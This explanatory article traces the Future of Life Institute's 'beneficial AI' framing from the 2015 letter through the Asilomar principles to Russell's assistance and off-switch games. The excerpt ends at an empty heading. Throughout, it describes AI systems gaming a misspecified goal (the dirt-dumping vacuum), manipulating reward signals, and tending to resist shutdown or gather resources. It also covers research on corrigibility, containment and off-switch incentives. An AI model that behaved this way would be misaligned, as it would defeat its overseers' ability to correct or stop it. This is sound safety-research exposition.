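# "Beneficial AI": the Future of Life Institute's framing of AI safety from 2015, and what became of it

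## What did "robust and beneficial" mean in the 2015 open letter?

"Beneficial AI" means artificial intelligence that is good for society, or research meant to bring it about. The phrase spread largely through the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014 by the physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others. In January 2015 FLI published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to fund such research. The word "beneficial" later appeared in the titles of two more FLI conferences.

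Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Neither existed in 2015, and researchers disagreed widely about the chances of building them. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that could follow if people lost control of them. AI ethics deals with fairness, privacy, accountability and other social effects of AI, mostly of systems already in use. The research agenda that came with FLI's letter included both safety and ethics.

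### The conference and the letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The organisers wanted to identify research that could maximise AI's future benefits while avoiding pitfalls, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). They admitted no journalists and applied a stricter version of the Chatham House Rule. The usual rule lets participants repeat what they heard without identifying who said it, but here they needed the speaker's permission to share any talk or statement. The public record is therefore thin, consisting mostly of a programme, some slides and the letter itself.

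The programme covered both near and distant concerns. Economists discussed how to capture the gains from AI without wrecking the labour market, and lawyers discussed liability for self-driving cars. Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", on the possibility that an AI system could improve itself rapidly and repeatedly. In *2015*, FLI's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, and that "essentially everyone" had signed the letter by its end. This is the host's own account, and the agreement was so broad partly because the guests included staff of several institutes that already worked on the dangers of advanced AI.

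Just over 70 people had signed the letter when Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk posted the text on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total reached about 8,600 by the end of the year, and the counter on FLI's page stood at 11,251 in September 2026. The signatories were unusually varied. They included Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the three founders of DeepMind, the chief executive of Nvidia and Stephen Hawking. Eliezer Yudkowsky also signed. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit working on how to align superintelligent systems with human interests.

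*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, is four paragraphs long, and its strongest word for what might go wrong is "pitfalls". It begins with the previous 20 years of AI research, which had concentrated on building intelligent agents. These are systems that perceive an environment and act in it, and they count as intelligent to the extent that they make good decisions, plans or inferences. The techniques are "neutral with respect to purpose", so a better planning algorithm makes better plans for whatever goal it is given. This neutrality mattered less while the work stayed in laboratories, but by 2015 small improvements in performance were worth large sums, which attracted more investment and led to further improvements. The signatories concluded that researchers should now work on making AI benefit society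 as well as on making it more capable. They acknowledged that a 2008–09 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, had similar motives.

The letter says AI should be robust and beneficial, and explains both adjectives with a single clause: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The longer agenda attached to it treats them separately, asking for AI that is "beneficial to society" and also "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". So "beneficial" is the aim, and "robust" describes how reliably a system achieves it. The letter's clause explains "robust" much better than "beneficial", because a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still be bad for everyone else, and neither text specifies who "we" are.

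### The research agenda

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote the agenda with Daniel Dewey of Oxford and Tegmark. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) shares its title with the letter and splits the work into a short-term half and a long-term half.

The short-term half of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins with economics, asking which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers. It suggests that AI might increase total wealth while concentrating it, with the resulting gaps falling unevenly by race, class and gender. It calls for research on retraining, tax and basic income, and on whether GDP per head would still be a useful measure in a heavily automated economy. Under law and ethics, it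 asks whether a ban on autonomous weapons could be defined and enforced, and what happens to privacy when software can interpret camera footage and emails. On liability, it notes that if self-driving cars halved the 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, manufacturers might face 20,000 lawsuits rather than gratitude for the lives saved.

The rest of the short-term half covers computer science research on robustness. Russell and colleagues distinguish four ways a system can fail, each with its own line of research, and for three of them they give a question an engineer might ask.

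Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, and it answers the question "Did I build the system right?" Engineers had already done this for some conventional software, including seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that they checked mathematically against its specification. AI is harder to verify because a robot acts in surroundings its designers know only in part, while an operating system runs on a machine whose behaviour they know. If the robot also learns, the available guarantees mostly cover unrealistically simple settings and need impractically large amounts of data.

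Validity concerns whether a system that meets its formal requirements might still do things nobody wanted: "Did I build the right system?" Control is people's ability to intervene once the system is running: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The obvious test bed was the self-driving car, which has to hand control back to a person safely. Security means preventing outsiders from deliberately manipulating the system. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" predicts that AI will become a larger target for cyberattacks and also be used in them.

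### The vacuum cleaner

Verification and validity are easy to confuse, and the difference between them determines how far a proof can show that a machine is beneficial. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the form of a verification theorem as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." For a self-driving car, φ might include working brakes and a dry road, and ψ might be that the car always stops before a red light. A machine with such a proof can still fail to be beneficial in two ways: φ may be false in practice, or the machine may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways people don't want.

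The assumption φ may be false in the real world. On an icy road, the car slides through the light even though the proof is correct. Or the machine may satisfy ψ exactly, but people may hate the result.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates the second kind of failure with an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. The best way to meet that goal is to dump and collect the same dirt forever. If a room holds 100 grams of dust, collecting it once scores 100, but collecting it ten times, by dumping it back onto the carpet between passes, scores 1,000.

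The motor works, the container empties as the designers assumed it would, and the behaviour satisfies ψ as they wrote it. The error is in ψ, which specified the quantity of dirt collected when it should have specified the cleanliness of the floor. In a mixed case, the harm comes from satisfying ψ while φ is false. Suppose the designers correct the goal to a clean floor and assume that everything lying on a floor is rubbish. If somebody drops an earring, the machine meets the goal by removing it along with the dirt, which causes harm only because the assumption is false.

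Anyone can spot the mistake in the vacuum's goal, but only because people already know what they want from a vacuum cleaner, and no theorem contains that knowledge. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that the specification ψ cannot itself be verified, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check it against. One therefore cannot straightforwardly prove that a machine satisfying ψ is beneficial. They add that programmers often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code.

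This admission is awkward because the agenda defines robustness as guaranteed benefit, yet the guarantee covers only ψ. Still, it was the honest position in 2015, and it identifies the problem that Russell later tried to solve with his own formal definition.

### The long-term half

The second half of the agenda is about systems that would learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues gave no date for such systems, but argued that few researchers would confidently call the chance of building them negligible, given the record of such predictions. For example, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. A non-negligible probability is enough to justify a small research budget, much as it is enough to justify home insurance.

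Some of the long-term problems are the short-term ones with higher stakes, but verification raises a new problem when a system can rewrite itself. Suppose a machine may adopt a new version of itself only after proving that the new version will act safely, and the new version will also act only on what it can prove safe. To trust its successor's proofs, the machine must prove that the successor's proof system is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a disastrous action is safe. But if the successor uses the same proof system, the machine has to prove its own system consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of sufficient strength. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" left open whether this obstacle could be overcome.

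Validity becomes the problem of value learning. Writing human preferences down as a formula looks hopeless over a broad domain. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that nobody could encode even a literal version of a body of law, and that the literal version would work badly because legislators assume readers who share their background values. If a system is trained by reward instead, a capable enough one may manipulate the reward signal and neglect the task. The paper also mentions inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches somebody act and infers what that person prefers, but work on this method had mostly made the large assumption that people are rational or nearly so.

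Two further problems concern control, and both follow from ordinary goals. A system choosing the actions that best complete its task will tend to avoid being switched off or repurposed, because it could not then complete the task. It will also tend to gather resources, information and freedom of action, because these help with almost any task. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the document accompanying the letter, proposed work on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction, and on goals of deliberately limited scope. It also suggested research on containers that could hold a badly behaved system if control failed.

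"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses superintelligence in only a few paragraphs near the end, largely by quoting others. One source is the AAAI panel, whose members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion but wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

Some critics had called the agenda "anti-AI", a label that Russell and colleagues "vigorously" rejected in their conclusion. They replied that AI's growing capability plainly increases its potential effect on society and that AI researchers have a duty to make that effect beneficial, and said they believed this was possible. This reply is mostly about their motives, but the agenda's content supports it. The agenda contains no call to slow down, and one of its suggested tests for a good policy is whether it avoids stifling desirable technology. The signatures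 of people who ran large AI laboratories are further evidence that the agenda wasn't anti-AI.

### The grants

Musk announced his donation at the end of the conference. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". FLI invited proposals for research that would make AI more robust or beneficial and excluded research that would only make it more capable. It gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then. About 300 applicants requested a total of $105 million, and 37 projects won funding.

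Sources give different totals because they count different things. FLI set aside $6 million of Musk's $10 million for this round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose staff had followed the selection, added $1,186,000 so that strong proposals would not go unfunded. This made nearly $7.2 million available, which is the source of the "about $7 million" in the announcements. The individual awards in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to about $6.7 million, the best figure for what FLI recommended. FLI's later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million without a breakdown, perhaps because some teams never drew their full award.

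The table sorts the published list by subject. The division is approximate, since several projects straddle the line between computer science and ethics.

| Kind of grant | Number | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly computer science | 25 | $4.0 million | 60% |
| Policy research centre (Oxford, with Cambridge) | 1 | $1.5 million | 22% |
| Law, ethics, economics and forecasting | 7 | $0.7 million | 11% |
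| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | 7% |

Russell received the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how to align a machine's values with a person's. Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, studied "unknown unknowns", the features of the world that a system's designers never anticipated. MIRI received $250,000 for work on superintelligence. Other grants funded Heather Roff's research on human control of autonomous weapons and Michael Webb's on tax policy for an automated economy.

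A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed the results. FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. The reviewers thought the programme had probably made safety research more respectable among academics, though they could not say by how much. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the reviewers expected a single graduate student to cost. Deep learning, the technique behind most of the AI progress that followed, was under-represented among the winners, and Open Philanthropy suspected that pressure to keep budgets low had deterred some strong applicants.

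The reviewers had also grown more worried about researchers who relabeled their existing work as safety research without changing it. The terms of the competition may have made that easier. Some applicants had complained that they could not tell what was eligible, and "robust" was broad enough to cover a lot of ordinary work on reliable software.

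## What did "beneficial" come to mean at Asilomar in 2017, and in "beneficial AGI" after it?

In January 2017 the researchers FLI had funded met for a two-day workshop at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to report their progress. A larger conference, "Beneficial AI 2017", followed. FLI wanted to find out whether the people developing AI shared a vision for it, and the attendees turned what they agreed on into 23 short statements, the Asilomar AI Principles. The principles give "beneficial" far more content than the 2015 letter did, but they still don't define it.

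### How the attendees chose the principles

The organisers began with existing reports on AI's opportunities and dangers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). They compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology and merged the overlapping ones into draft principles. They then surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily in response. At the conference, small groups discussed the new draft, added some principles, improved others and sometimes wrote rival versions of the same one. All participants then gave their views on every version in a final survey, and FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported.

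*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 people at the event. Many of them ran AI companies or soon would, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Economists and philosophers also came, as did the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a campaigner from Human Rights Watch.

If all 155 voted, any 16 of them could block a principle, so inoffensive wording was more likely to pass than wording that committed people to something. FLI had also chosen the voters, so the result doesn't show what AI researchers in general thought, let alone the public. It is better evidence of which promises the people building advanced AI were willing to endorse in 2017, though even that was hard to establish. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Gizmodo it was "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive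 identity" (quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*).

### What the principles ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its 23 principles into three groups. Five, on research issues, cover funding and the conduct of researchers. Thirteen, on ethics and values, cover topics such as safety, privacy and autonomous weapons. The last five, on longer-term issues, cover systems far more capable than those of 2017.

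Under principle 1, the goal of AI research is "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", and readers have to work out what "beneficial" means from the other 22 principles. The 2015 clause about systems doing what we want reappears in principle 2, but only to explain "robust". "Beneficial" is therefore mostly about who gains from AI and who decides about it. The table shows the principles most relevant to the definition.

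| Type of demand | Principles | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Safety (6), Failure Transparency (7), Value Alignment (10) | Systems stay secure throughout their working lives, people can discover why one caused harm, and its goals agree with human values |
| Distributive | Shared Benefit (14), Shared Prosperity (15) | AI helps as many people as possible, and everyone gets part of the wealth |
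| Political | Race Avoidance (5), Human Control (16), Non-subversion (17), AI Arms Race (18) | Developers cooperate on safety, people choose what to delegate, control of AI doesn't undermine civic life, and states avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons |

The Common Good principle (23) permits developing superintelligence only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and to benefit humanity rather than a single state or organisation. Together, the principles imply that AI is beneficial if it reliably acts on human values, its gains reach nearly everyone, and people keep the power to decide how to use it.

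The list is not ranked, and these requirements can conflict. Suppose a hospital's AI system correctly predicts that a doctor's decision will kill a patient who wants to live. Value Alignment seems to support letting the system overrule the doctor, but Human Control leaves that choice to people. Shared Benefit is also hard to reconcile with principle 22, which requires strict control of systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Giving everybody such a system might empower the most people, but nobody could then supervise all of its users. This conflict later divided the advocates of beneficial AGI.

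Under principle 10, Value Alignment, AI should agree with human values, but principle 2 includes "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the topics that still need research.

In their comments, signatories interpreted the principles differently. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, wanted value alignment to cover machines that advise a human decision-maker as well as highly autonomous ones. Yoshua Bengio linked the sharing of AI's gains to safety, arguing that people in a more equal society would be less likely to misuse AI.

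Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the principles with a reservation about Capability Caution (19), which advises against strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI because experts don't agree on any. Weld accepted it as a scientist but was bothered by its apparent implication that superhuman general AI might arrive very soon. He thought this distracted from job loss, the need for guaranteed health care and a basic income, and terrorists' use of AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a safety researcher at the University of Louisville, defended the principle by analogy with cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case.

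Weld had reason to find the text one-sided. Although it makes no prediction about timing, it warns against assuming limits but not against assuming rapid progress. Its warning about limits looks sound in hindsight. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading firms believed they could be close to automating AI research. This doesn't settle whether Weld was right about what deserved attention in 2017.

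### Blue and Hogan's critique

Blue and Hogan (2024) criticize the principles in detail in *Getting democracy wrong*. They argue that the wording is vague, that FLI's process for producing the principles shut out the public, and that the list promotes longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority now.

Their examples of vagueness are uneven. They ask what makes an exchange between researchers and policymakers "healthy", as principle 3 requires, and the text doesn't define the word. They also point out that the privacy principle (12) covers data people generate but omits data others collect about them. This gap is real, though principle 13 partly fills it by restricting how AI may be applied to personal data, whatever its source. They are less convincing when they find a hint of longtermism in Shared Benefit's phrase "as many people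 as possible", because the principle doesn't mention future generations and a government could use the same words about a vaccine.

The objection to the process rests on a comparison with an earlier meeting at Asilomar. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues called for a pause in research that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975, 140 scientists met there with a handful of lawyers and journalists and worked out how to resume the research, mainly by containing the new organisms. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded. Admirers regard this as a model of responsible science. Blue and Hogan object that the experts decided which risks deserved discussion as well as how to manage them, so the public could only react.

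Some of the original organisers later shared part of this doubt. Blue and Hogan report that participants at a reunion 25 years later agreed that the model no longer suited biology, partly because commercial interests had grown so strong. Berg himself warned that it would be "too late" for this kind of self-government once company scientists dominated a field.

FLI's own account largely supports the objection. FLI drafted the list and chose the voters, and company leaders voted on principles for their own industry. The public could comment only after the vote, through the moderated forum described in FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*. There was also no equivalent of the National Institutes of Health, which could attach conditions to its grants. For a 2026 declaration on AI, FLI instead gathered unions, churches and political groups and deliberately invited nobody from the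 industry, though the meeting was still private and by invitation.

Blue and Hogan are less reliable on who attended the conference and what it covered. They put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number on Conn's list. They name Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, among the scholars who were absent, but Conn's photo caption includes her. Kate Crawford, another well-known critic, spoke on a panel about law. Blue and Hogan also describe the conference as focused on existential risk and "doomsday speculations", but only one of its five main sessions was on superintelligence. The others covered progress since 2015, economics, human-level AI, and law and ethics.

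Their charge that longtermism displaced concern for present harms is therefore too strong, but it has some basis in the text. The 2015 research agenda had noted that AI's economic effects might fall unevenly by race, class and gender. No Asilomar principle mentions discrimination or bias, although the list covers machines that redesign themselves. None addresses the possibility that people might decide not to build superintelligence.

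### Signatures, resolutions and the race

FLI's counter for the principles stands at 5,720 signatures. State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) gives the same total, made up of 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. California's legislature had already endorsed the principles in a 2018 resolution, ACR 215. The 2023 text would have expressed support for them again, as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, and its only instruction was for a clerk to send out copies. A policy database lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the legislative session ended that day and unfinished measures lapsed, so lawmakers may never have passed it.

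FLI itself used the principles as a standard in its March 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited principle 20, that advanced AI should be planned for with suitable care and resources, and said that nobody was doing such planning.

Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", has been tested hardest. Under this principle, developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Despite the title, a company could move as fast as it liked and still comply, provided it worked with its rivals to maintain those standards.

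In March 2026 FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre accused former colleagues of failing on both counts. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge, reports that he described them as heads of major corporations trying to reach AGI before their rivals and to satisfy shareholders before addressing safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had all signed the principles. Aguirre was campaigning against these companies at the time, and in an FLI press release that month he called their work a "reckless race-to-replace humans".

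Company employees have since confirmed much of what he said about competition. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international work on tools to control the pace. Amodei signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

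Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains the difficulty through game theory. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down rather than all race. But a lab that keeps going gains ground if its rivals stop and avoids falling behind if they don't, so each has a reason to continue whatever the others do. American companies also fear losing their lead to China, and a voluntary principle changes none of these incentives.

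The signatories have plainly not avoided a race. It is harder to judge from statements of this kind whether they have also cut corners, which is what principle 5 actually forbids. *Pacing the Frontier*, nine years after Asilomar, is an example of cooperation across companies, but its signatories were asking for tools that did not yet exist. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the labs to begin designing these tools voluntarily, without waiting for the government.

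### From beneficial AI to beneficial AGI

By 2019 many organisations were working on the safety of current and near-future AI, so FLI turned to AGI. It held a conference in Puerto Rico that January, returning to the island. Gronlund (2019) writes in *Beneficial AGI 2019* that the aim was to go beyond reducing risks and design AGI that would "help us create the best future for humanity". The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) lists staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese company Tencent.

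At Asilomar the organisers had looked for statements that nearly everyone accepted. In 2019 they surveyed the participants and built panels around the questions that divided them most, under the heading "destination":

- Should we build superintelligence?
- What should happen to humans?
- Who or what should be in control?
- Would we prefer AGI to be conscious?
- What goal should civilization strive for?

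People whom FLI had invited to a meeting on beneficial AGI disagreed about what counts as a good outcome. Two researchers could agree on every technical detail of value alignment while one wanted people to stay in control permanently and the other wanted machines to take over eventually. The Asilomar wording allowed both views, since principle 23 restricts the purpose of superintelligence without settling whether anyone should build it.

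The rest of the programme dealt with technical safety and cooperation between companies and governments. One debate was about whether near-term and long-term safety work help or hinder each other. On the last morning the participants voted on which actions to prioritise, but the conference produced no counterpart to the 23 principles.

### Goertzel's beneficial AGI

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI", signed FLI's 2015 letter but had long held a different view of how to make AGI safe. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012), published two years before FLI existed, argued that nobody was likely to find a way to guarantee that advanced AGI would be friendly. Goertzel and Pitt rejected both holding back AGI's development and rushing ahead without precautions. They proposed developing it in the open while improving the odds that it would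 be friendly.

Goertzel now runs SingularityNET, which builds decentralised AI on blockchains, and uses "beneficial AGI" as the name of his own conferences. The first took place in Panama City from 27 February to 1 March 2024, according to The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023). It opened with talks on AGI's risks, ethics and governance, followed by sessions that participants organised themselves. The stream was free to watch. *BGI 25*, the organisers' page for the next summit, gives a total of over 1,100 participants in person and online.

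During the planning, the organisers coined the abbreviation BGI, for "beneficial general intelligence". Wood and Angelica (2024) report in *From AGI to BGI* that Goertzel's opening talk called for faster progress and for measures to "defend" against harm and "decentralize" control. They add that participants liked both words but many were unsure what they implied. Wood advises SingularityNET and was hardly a neutral observer, which makes this admission of uncertainty more credible.

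A second summit took place in Istanbul from 21 to 23 October 2025. Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025) describes a debate in which Goertzel and the futurist Max More defended a "proactionary" approach to AGI against Wood and the biotechnologist Gregory Stock, who argued for precaution. Yampolskiy also spoke, arguing that nobody could reliably control a superintelligence.

In his 2026 essay *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel argues that "alignment" is the wrong target. He thinks people need machines that are willing to help and that meet a condition he calls "acatastrophe", which means never destroying or gravely harming humanity. These machines would not have to share all human values. He then asks which way of building AGI is most likely to meet the acatastrophe condition.

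Goertzel argues that a pause in AI development is enforceable only if advanced AI needs huge data centres that inspectors can find. His own system, Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve, and he designed it to run on ordinary computers scattered around the world. If AGI can run that way, governments have nothing to inspect and secrecy won't contain it for long. He thinks the safest arrangement would then be a network that many people own and whose reasoning anyone can examine, rather than control by a company, which ultimately serves its shareholders, or a state, which seeks its own dominance.

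The obvious danger is that somebody copies the system and removes its safeguards. Goertzel accepts that this is easy with ordinary open models, whose files anyone can download and retrain. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he proposes to protect the part of Hyperon that chooses each reasoning step. The network would split this controller into encrypted pieces on many machines, which would jointly compute each step without ever assembling the whole controller, so a thief who took one machine would get only a fragment. The design has to satisfy *F* < *θ* < *C*, where *F* is the most capability anyone could extract from the network, *θ* is the level at which a stolen system could cause a catastrophe, and *C* is the capability of the whole network.

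Goertzel acknowledges that an attacker could train an imitation on the network's answers, that a state might rebuild what it couldn't steal, and that rich participants could take control of the voting. He also imagines terrorists designing a bioweapon with an AGI only a tenth as capable as the global one. This example weakens his case more than he allows, because it lowers *θ* to a tenth of *C*, and the encryption must then keep every possible copy below that level. His case also depends on Hyperon or a similar system reaching AGI. If AGI first appears in the large data centres of today's leading companies, inspectors will have something to find, and a pause becomes more feasible than Goertzel assumes.

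FLI shares his fear of concentrated power but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Its 2026 declaration, whose text appears in *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats the Asilomar principle on human control almost word for word. It also calls for an off-switch on powerful systems, a ban on designs that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, and a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Hyperon is meant to revise its own code, and it is hard to see who could promptly switch off a network with no central operator. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) found a similar split among the leading companies over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. For FLI, AGI can be beneficial only if people can stop it and have agreed to its creation, whereas Goertzel relies on the system being open to inspection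 and having no owner.

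## Can an AI system be provably beneficial?

FLI and Goertzel disagree about what makes AGI beneficial, and neither has offered a definition precise enough to use in a theorem. Stuart Russell has tried to supply one. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". In *Provably Beneficial AI*, his slides for the 2017 Asilomar conference, he said he wanted a theorem showing that a person is better off with the robot. He and his colleagues have proved versions of it for simple mathematical models. Nobody has proved it for a general-purpose machine in the real world, and critics doubt that the assumptions behind the theorems could hold there.

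### Two definitions of "beneficial"

AI researchers have usually called a machine intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that this definition suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but not machines. A machine is beneficial, on his view, to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve *our* objectives. He gives three principles for building one:

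1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is uncertain at first about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

These principles remove the fixed objective, which caused the trouble with the vacuum cleaner and gives a capable machine a reason to avoid being switched off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His example from existing technology is the software that chooses what people see on social media to maximize clicks. He argues that it learns to make users more predictable as well as to suit their tastes.

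Researchers had long neglected uncertainty about objectives because it often makes no difference. A machine that is unsure which of two objectives is right, and can't learn more about them, behaves exactly as if its objective were the average of the two. This is no longer true if the machine can learn more about what people want, for example by seeing somebody reach for its off switch.

In *'Beneficial'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) of MIRI reserves the word for whatever is really good by the speaker's own ideal standard, with no mistakes in the evaluation. If everybody wanted cockfights, a machine that arranged them would be beneficial by Russell's definition, but Yudkowsky could say that everybody was wrong. Russell's definition is much easier to turn into mathematics, though Yudkowsky's is useful for describing what the mathematics might miss, such as a machine that only fools people into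 thinking it is good.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, turned the principles into a game, which researchers now call an assistance game. The two players, a human and a robot, receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, both players' actions and a parameter θ that represents the human's preferences. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of θ and updates it by watching what the human does.

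The robot learns the human's desires without copying them. It can learn that somebody wants coffee in the morning without wanting coffee itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate with office supplies. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, they would make two paperclips when working alone, worth 1.04. But a robot that took this as a strong preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 and shows the robot that they value the two almost equally. The robot can then make 50 of each, worth 50.

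Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan over everything it might learn. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational.

### The off-switch game

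The best-known result concerns a very small assistance game. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot with one possible action, worth U to the human, where the robot doesn't know U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the expected value. Acting or switching off, whichever looks better, is worth max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less, because the human knows whether the action is good and the robot doesn't.

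Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, and that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*.

| Robot's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 7 − 10*e* |

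Waiting is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.3, which is also the probability that the action is bad. If the robot is 99% sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10*e*, so *e* must be below 0.01. In this example, a robot inclined to act defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. That is sensible when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, because the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off, but it is dangerous when the robot is overconfident.

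Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In their model, the human errs less often when more is at stake, rather than at a constant rate *e*. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled a human of limited rationality who sends the machine messages about their own preferences. They again found that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

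The theorem is that a robot whose only aim is the human's payoff never loses by letting a rational human decide whether it acts, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. This assumes that the human knows what the action would do, that asking does not itself reduce the payoff, and that the game has one round. The gain is also measured by the robot's own estimates, so whether the human is actually better off depends on how accurate the robot's probabilities are.

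### When the robot's model is wrong

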